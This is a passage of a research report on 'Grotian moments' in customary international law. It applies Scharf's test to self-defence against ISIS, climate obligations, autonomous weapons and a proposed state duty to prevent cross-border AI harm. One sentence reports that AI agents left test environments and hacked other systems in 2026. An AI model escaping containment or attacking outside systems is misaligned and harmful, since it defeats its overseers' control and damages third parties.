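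On 31 October 2015 ISIS bombed a Russian airliner over the Sinai desert, and on 13 November it attacked a stadium and a concert hall in Paris. Scharf counts more than 824 people killed or injured. A week after the Paris attacks, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2249, which called for "all necessary measures" to eradicate the group's safe haven. Within two weeks the British Parliament voted 397 to 223 to join the bombing in Syria, although many members had earlier thought the bombing had no legal justification. Scharf concludes that the resolution "capped a Grotian Moment".

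One objection is that the resolution did not authorise force. It does not use the word "authorizes" or mention Chapter VII of the Charter, under which the Council can permit force. The legal scholar Marc Weller concluded that it gave states no "fresh authority" to act. Scharf agrees, but says that the Council confirmed an existing right of self-defence. His main evidence is a statement by the French representative, who had sponsored the text, that collective action could now rest on Article 51, the Charter's provision on self-defence.

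This was one government's reading of the resolution, which calls for measures "in compliance with international law" and leaves open what the law permits in Syria. Russia could vote for it without accepting the American argument, because the Syrian government had invited Russian forces into the country. The Council also has only fifteen members, so a unanimous vote there is weaker evidence of what states generally accept than a unanimous vote in the General Assembly.

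Specialists remained divided afterwards. Marxsen and Peters, in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (2019), sum up a debate among three scholars who each reached a different answer. One of them, Tladi, concluded from the Charter and recent practice that self-defence against an "innocent" state is unlawful. Disagreement among scholars does not prove disagreement among states, but experts would probably not be this far apart four years later if a rule had clearly gained recognition. The bombing campaign and the British vote show that some governments had come to accept the American position, but they do not show general acceptance, so the case does not clearly pass Scharf's third question.

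The speed of the change is also doubtful. The Council acted twenty days after the airliner was destroyed, but the United States had been making its argument since 2001, so the change took fourteen years if measured from then.

### Climate change

In a 2024 article, Scharf asks whether climate change will bring the next Grotian moment. The older environmental law comes from the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941. Fumes from a Canadian smelter had drifted into Washington State, and the tribunal held that a state must prevent such harm to its neighbours and pay for it when it occurs. Greenhouse gases do not fit this model well, because they come from everywhere and affect the whole planet. Scharf thinks the treaties have failed to fill the gap, since the Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on contributions that each government sets for itself.

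Scharf sees the start of a new rule in the General Assembly's July 2022 resolution declaring a healthy environment to be a human right. No state voted against it, but the United States, which voted in favour, said the resolution was not "a statement of current international law". By Scharf's own criteria for resolutions, such a statement counts against treating the vote as *opinio juris*. He answers that the resolution can still help form the rule if state practice follows, and he counts the decisions of national and international courts as part of that practice. International courts, unlike national ones, are not organs of a state, and relying on their decisions is open to Mégret's objection that judges take over the making of law.

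Several such decisions were pending when Scharf wrote. The General Assembly had asked the ICJ in March 2023 to advise on states' climate obligations, at the urging of Vanuatu, an island state threatened by rising seas. Three climate cases were also before the European Court of Human Rights. Scharf concluded that the shift was "poised" to culminate in a Grotian moment through these decisions. He expected a rule that would hold states responsible for failing to regulate emissions from businesses under their jurisdiction, wherever the harm occurred.

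This rule would be harder to establish quickly than the right to the continental shelf because it would burden the largest emitters, whose practice counts heavily, although island states are specially affected as well. In a related proposal, some states want to freeze the limits of their maritime zones so that they do not lose waters as their coasts recede. Árnadóttir (2021), in *The Impact of Sea Level Rise on Maritime Limits*, thought such proposals were unlikely to change the law of the sea.

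In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change, and dismissed two other climate cases as inadmissible. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, including by regulating private emitters. It also found that the Law of the Sea Convention does not oblige states to redraw their maritime limits as the sea rises.

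The duty to regulate emitters is close to what Scharf predicted, but he had expected a new rule. The ICJ derived the duty from the established duty to prevent environmental harm, which in its view already covered the new hazard. It did not declare that the right to a healthy environment had become custom.

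## Whether AI could bring about fast change in customary law

Few writers have connected Grotian moments with AI, and the most direct link is a single question from Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University. In *Time, Technology, and International Law*, which introduced an American Society of International Law panel on fast-changing technologies, including AI, Lubin asked whether the doctrine could help in responding to the risks of such technologies. He did not answer, and remarked that each of the questions he listed could be the basis of a doctoral dissertation.

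Zhang, in *Towards the Next “Grotian Moment”*, a McGill University paper, applies the term "Grotian moment" to cyber sovereignty, meaning a state's authority over networks and data in its territory and its freedom from outside interference there. Zhang thinks governments already share a minimum consensus and wants the United Nations to put it into a binding declaration and states to work out detailed rules together afterwards. But such a declaration could bind states only through custom or a treaty. The consensus is also shallow. UN experts agreed in 2013 that sovereignty applies to information technology, but Zhang concedes that states do not agree on how international law applies in cyberspace. Governments could likewise all endorse "human control" of AI and mean different things by it.

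Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, considers how AI might affect international law as a whole. *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas 2021) describes three ways in which AI could displace law. Governments might automate rule-making and dispute settlement, automate monitoring and enforcement, or replace legal rules with technical systems that control behaviour directly. Maas thinks such tools could either repair the divisions between different bodies of international law or deepen them. Their effect on custom is also uncertain. Software that reads every government's statements might find practice by poorer states that lawyers now overlook, as Chimni complains. But a state that can control conduct by technical means has less reason to seek other states' acceptance of a rule.

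None of this applies Scharf's three-question test to AI. The analysis below, which applies the test to two candidate rules, is original to this report.

### Why AI is a hard case for custom

Custom gives extra weight to specially affected states. Lubin asks whether, for a technology, these are the states that use it, those that might use it, or the victims and potential victims of its abuse. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of Maas's 2025 book, points out that a few firms in a few countries control the computing power, cloud services and models at the frontier of AI. If only the home states of those firms are specially affected, a handful of governments could block any rule. If potential victims count too, nearly every state qualifies and the category no longer distinguishes between states. In 1969 the ICJ referred to states' interests, not their capabilities,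 which favours the wider reading. Even so, it would be hard to call a rule on advanced AI general if the United States rejected it.

Most states also have little practice of their own on AI governance. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to fast change in customary law for AI than it was for earlier technologies. Governments can't accept or protest against conduct they don't know about. Radio amateurs around the world picked up Sputnik's signal, so no government could miss it. But armies do not publish how much targeting they leave to software alone, and developers protect their systems as trade secrets. Oversight can be secret too. Chesterman notes that when the Trump administration provided for government scrutiny of advanced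 models before release, it made the arrangement voluntary and classified the benchmarking process. Other states can't easily treat a classified test as a precedent.

Lubin also asks how companies' design decisions might affect custom. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, the conduct of private actors is not itself practice that creates custom, but it may be relevant when assessing what states do. For example, in the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which Chesterman mentions, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the company's Claude model not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. The department's response was state practice, but the request itself was not, even though it resembled a rule that many governments want.

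The last of these questions is whether a country can be a persistent objector to a technology, or to the technology's effects on its society. The doctrine only exempts a state from a rule. A government that objected to satellites in 1958 might have kept a legal grievance, but the satellites would still have passed overhead. Much the same is true of a state that objects to foreign AI systems reaching its people over the internet. The doctrine is more useful to states that build the technology, since they can escape restrictions that everyone else accepts by objecting early.

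### Human control over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each one. The first candidate rule would require people to keep control over such decisions. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Diplomatic activity on autonomous weapons increased in 2026. In August, the UN and the Red Cross called for urgent rules, and the Red Cross's president asked for a binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In early September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, 163 states supported a resolution on the subject in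 a General Assembly committee, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban.

The convention's members then met in Geneva in November for a review conference. At its midpoint, 98 states favoured a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Only 128 states took part, so this figure does not mean that support had collapsed since October.

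*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a critical account of the final days of the talks. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Delegates then argued over whether the new text would make law or mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. At about 2 a.m. on the Saturday, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer specified a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to mentioning prohibitions, and an hour and a half later both were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

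The chair said drafting would take place over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Løvold and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blame both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, although the overnight objections Løvold describes in detail were Russian.

Scharf's first question is whether the change is fundamental. With AI it probably is, though not obviously. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in wars from Ukraine to Lebanon and Iran. But Chesterman, discussing Maas's book, contrasts AI with space travel, which took states somewhere their laws had never applied. AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing law already covers, and the laws of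 war govern an attack with any weapon.

The second question is whether there is much less practice than custom usually requires. Little practice supports the rule, and the greater difficulty is that a good deal of practice goes against it, since states are using the weapons. Some armies keep a person in charge, but they may do so because they don't trust the software. In that case, their restraint is no better evidence of a legal duty than the missing prosecutions in the *Lotus* case.

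On the third question, the rule has clearly not gained recognition as custom. Most governments that ask for a treaty seem to want rules that do not yet exist, though some may believe that the law already requires human control and want it in writing. Two of the leading military powers resisted even a commitment to negotiate, and by Scharf's criteria for resolutions their opposition outweighs the 163 votes. Chesterman observes that states have tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments as their capacity to deploy the weapons rises, so the governments whose practice counts most are the least likely to agree.

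A permissive rule could form more easily than a restrictive one, as happened with satellites. Chesterman writes that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathised with its defence against Russia. Such silence can count as acceptance, and after a few more wars it might become evidence that these weapons are lawful without human control. The votes and the calls for a treaty work against this, because they put many states on record as wanting limits. That record may be the most useful legal effect of the resolutions, even if they never lead to a ban.

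A narrower restriction, a red line against AI in nuclear command and control, has better prospects. According to Chesterman, Maas finds that it appears to be gaining support. Nuclear powers would give up little by accepting it, since each already has reasons to keep a person in charge of a launch. But that self-interest would also make it hard to prove that they were complying out of a sense of legal obligation.

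### A duty to prevent serious harm abroad

The second candidate is a duty on each state to stop AI systems developed on its territory from causing serious harm in other countries. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a related obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues begin their argument with the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration on the environment set out in 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They regard it as a general principle of international law that now applies to public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment. They rely partly on a 2011 opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked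 precaution to a state's duty of due diligence over the contractors it sponsors. That duty applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but on this view their disagreement does not excuse governments from acting.

The second half of the argument rests on the right to life. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but it requires states to protect people from threats that private parties create. The UN Human Rights Committee applies this duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody has died, and in a case against Australia it considered harm from rising seas ten to fifteen years away. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied the duty to natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a person. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of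 Human Rights that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause significant damage to people abroad. They conclude that governments must assess the risks of AI and pass laws to control them, and that such laws would normally include licensing and supervision.

Several of these steps can be challenged, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority themselves. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The 2011 opinion referred only to a "trend" in that direction. One scholar they cite confines the principle to the environment, and others think it permits regulation without requiring it. The European Court has also used a stricter test when police fail to protect a particular person, asking whether they knew or should have known of a "real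 and immediate" risk to life. The risk of extinction from AI does not obviously meet that standard.

The *Trail Smelter* award and the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion already back the duty to prevent harm abroad, so it does not need all of this support. Harm from an AI system may fit *Trail Smelter* better than climate change does. In 2026 AI agents left test environments and hacked other systems. An incident like that has a particular source and particular victims, as the smelter's fumes did.

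But incidents contribute to custom only if governments treat them as matters between states. If the victims are abroad and their government protests to the developer's government, it makes a legal claim that other governments can support or reject. An incident that everyone leaves to the company and its regulator has little effect on international law. The attack must also be traceable. Chesterman proposes minimum transparency rules so that people can attribute an AI system's actions to a person, a company or a state. The duty would be hard to enforce without something like these rules.

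The candidate rule does somewhat better on Scharf's test than the rule on human control over weapons. The change may well be fundamental, since AI systems can act quickly, across borders and without instructions for each step. Some practice also supports the rule. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets obligations according to risk and requires that people be able to stop certain systems. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy in May 2024. At the AI Safety Summit in 2023, China's representative called the technology "uncertain, unexplainable", and the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed to cooperate.

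This practice is weak evidence of duties to other states, however, because governments pass AI laws mainly to protect their own citizens and markets. American practice has also been inconsistent. The next administration revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and in 2024 California's governor vetoed a state bill on catastrophic AI risks. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models (the numbers that a model learns in training). Its successor declined to enforce that rule but kept and adapted controls on advanced chips. These reversals, and the voluntary form of the later American testing scheme, suggest that the United States does not think international law dictates its AI policy.

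The latest UN vote also shows a lack of agreement, though on a different matter: the UN's role in discussing civilian uses of AI in development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before that process had held substantive talks. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. The vote shows that states are far from the unanimity on AI that supported the Nuremberg and space resolutions, although the 57 votes against the draft should not be read as a rejection of any duty to prevent harm.

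As a separate rule about AI, the duty therefore fails Scharf's third question. A court could still apply the general duty of prevention to AI, as the ICJ did for the climate, and this seems the most likely way for the AI duty to become law. The change would be quick, but it would extend an old rule. Druzin and colleagues likewise treat their obligation as part of existing law, so their argument does not depend on a Grotian moment.

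### Whether change has to wait for a crisis

Chesterman writes that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The taboo on chemical weapons owes much to their use in the First World War. Chesterman accepts that states can act quickly without a war, as they did with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. But action on climate change is still difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus, and AI is moving faster, with no consensus.

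The list explains institutions better than it explains custom, since the permissive rules on satellites and the continental shelf formed without a disaster. Chesterman's argument is stronger for rules that restrain powerful states. Even a crisis may not be enough, though, as the attacks of September 11 did not produce a generally accepted rule on self-defence.

Michal Saliternik and Sivan Shlomo Agon, who contributed to Lubin's panel, make the case for acting earlier and argue that international law is biased towards the short term. Nobody can forecast technology well, officials react more readily to dangers they can easily picture, and governments gain little from commitments whose benefits come after they leave office. Saliternik and Agon find these reasons understandable, but think the stakes can be so high, and the time to respond so short, that early measures are worthwhile even against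 unlikely harms. They suggest scientific advisory boards, among other bodies, to reduce the uncertainty.

Druzin and colleagues add that there may be only one chance to get AI right. They recall an ambassador for Vanuatu who told climate negotiators in 1991 that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

Chesterman's prediction that governments will wait may be right, and so may Saliternik and Agon's view that they should not. Drawing on the technology scholar David Collingridge, Chesterman explains that rules are easier to impose while a technology is young, but lawmakers then know less about what it will do. For custom, this favours general duties, such as due diligence, over detailed technical rules that may soon be out of date. It also favours preparing texts in advance. A crisis may create the will to act, but the General Assembly could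 affirm the Nuremberg principles so quickly in Resolution 95(I) because the Allies had already written a charter.

### Treaty or domestic law first

Domestic law has already moved ahead of any global treaty, and it can have effects abroad without one. Zhang gives the example of the EU's data protection law, which companies around the world follow because they want access to the European market. An AI law could spread in the same way. If many states copied it, their laws would count as practice, but companies that comply for commercial reasons do not create custom, and neither do governments that copy a law because it is convenient. For custom to form, some of those governments would have to say that they owe the protection to other states as well.

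Autonomous weapons are different, because governments rarely pass laws that restrict their own armies when rivals are unrestricted. A treaty is the more natural route, and Løvold concludes that states serious about one will have to negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where other states can veto it. That would probably be faster too. But if the United States and Russia stayed out, the treaty would not bind them, and their continued objection would make it very hard to argue that the rule had become customary law.
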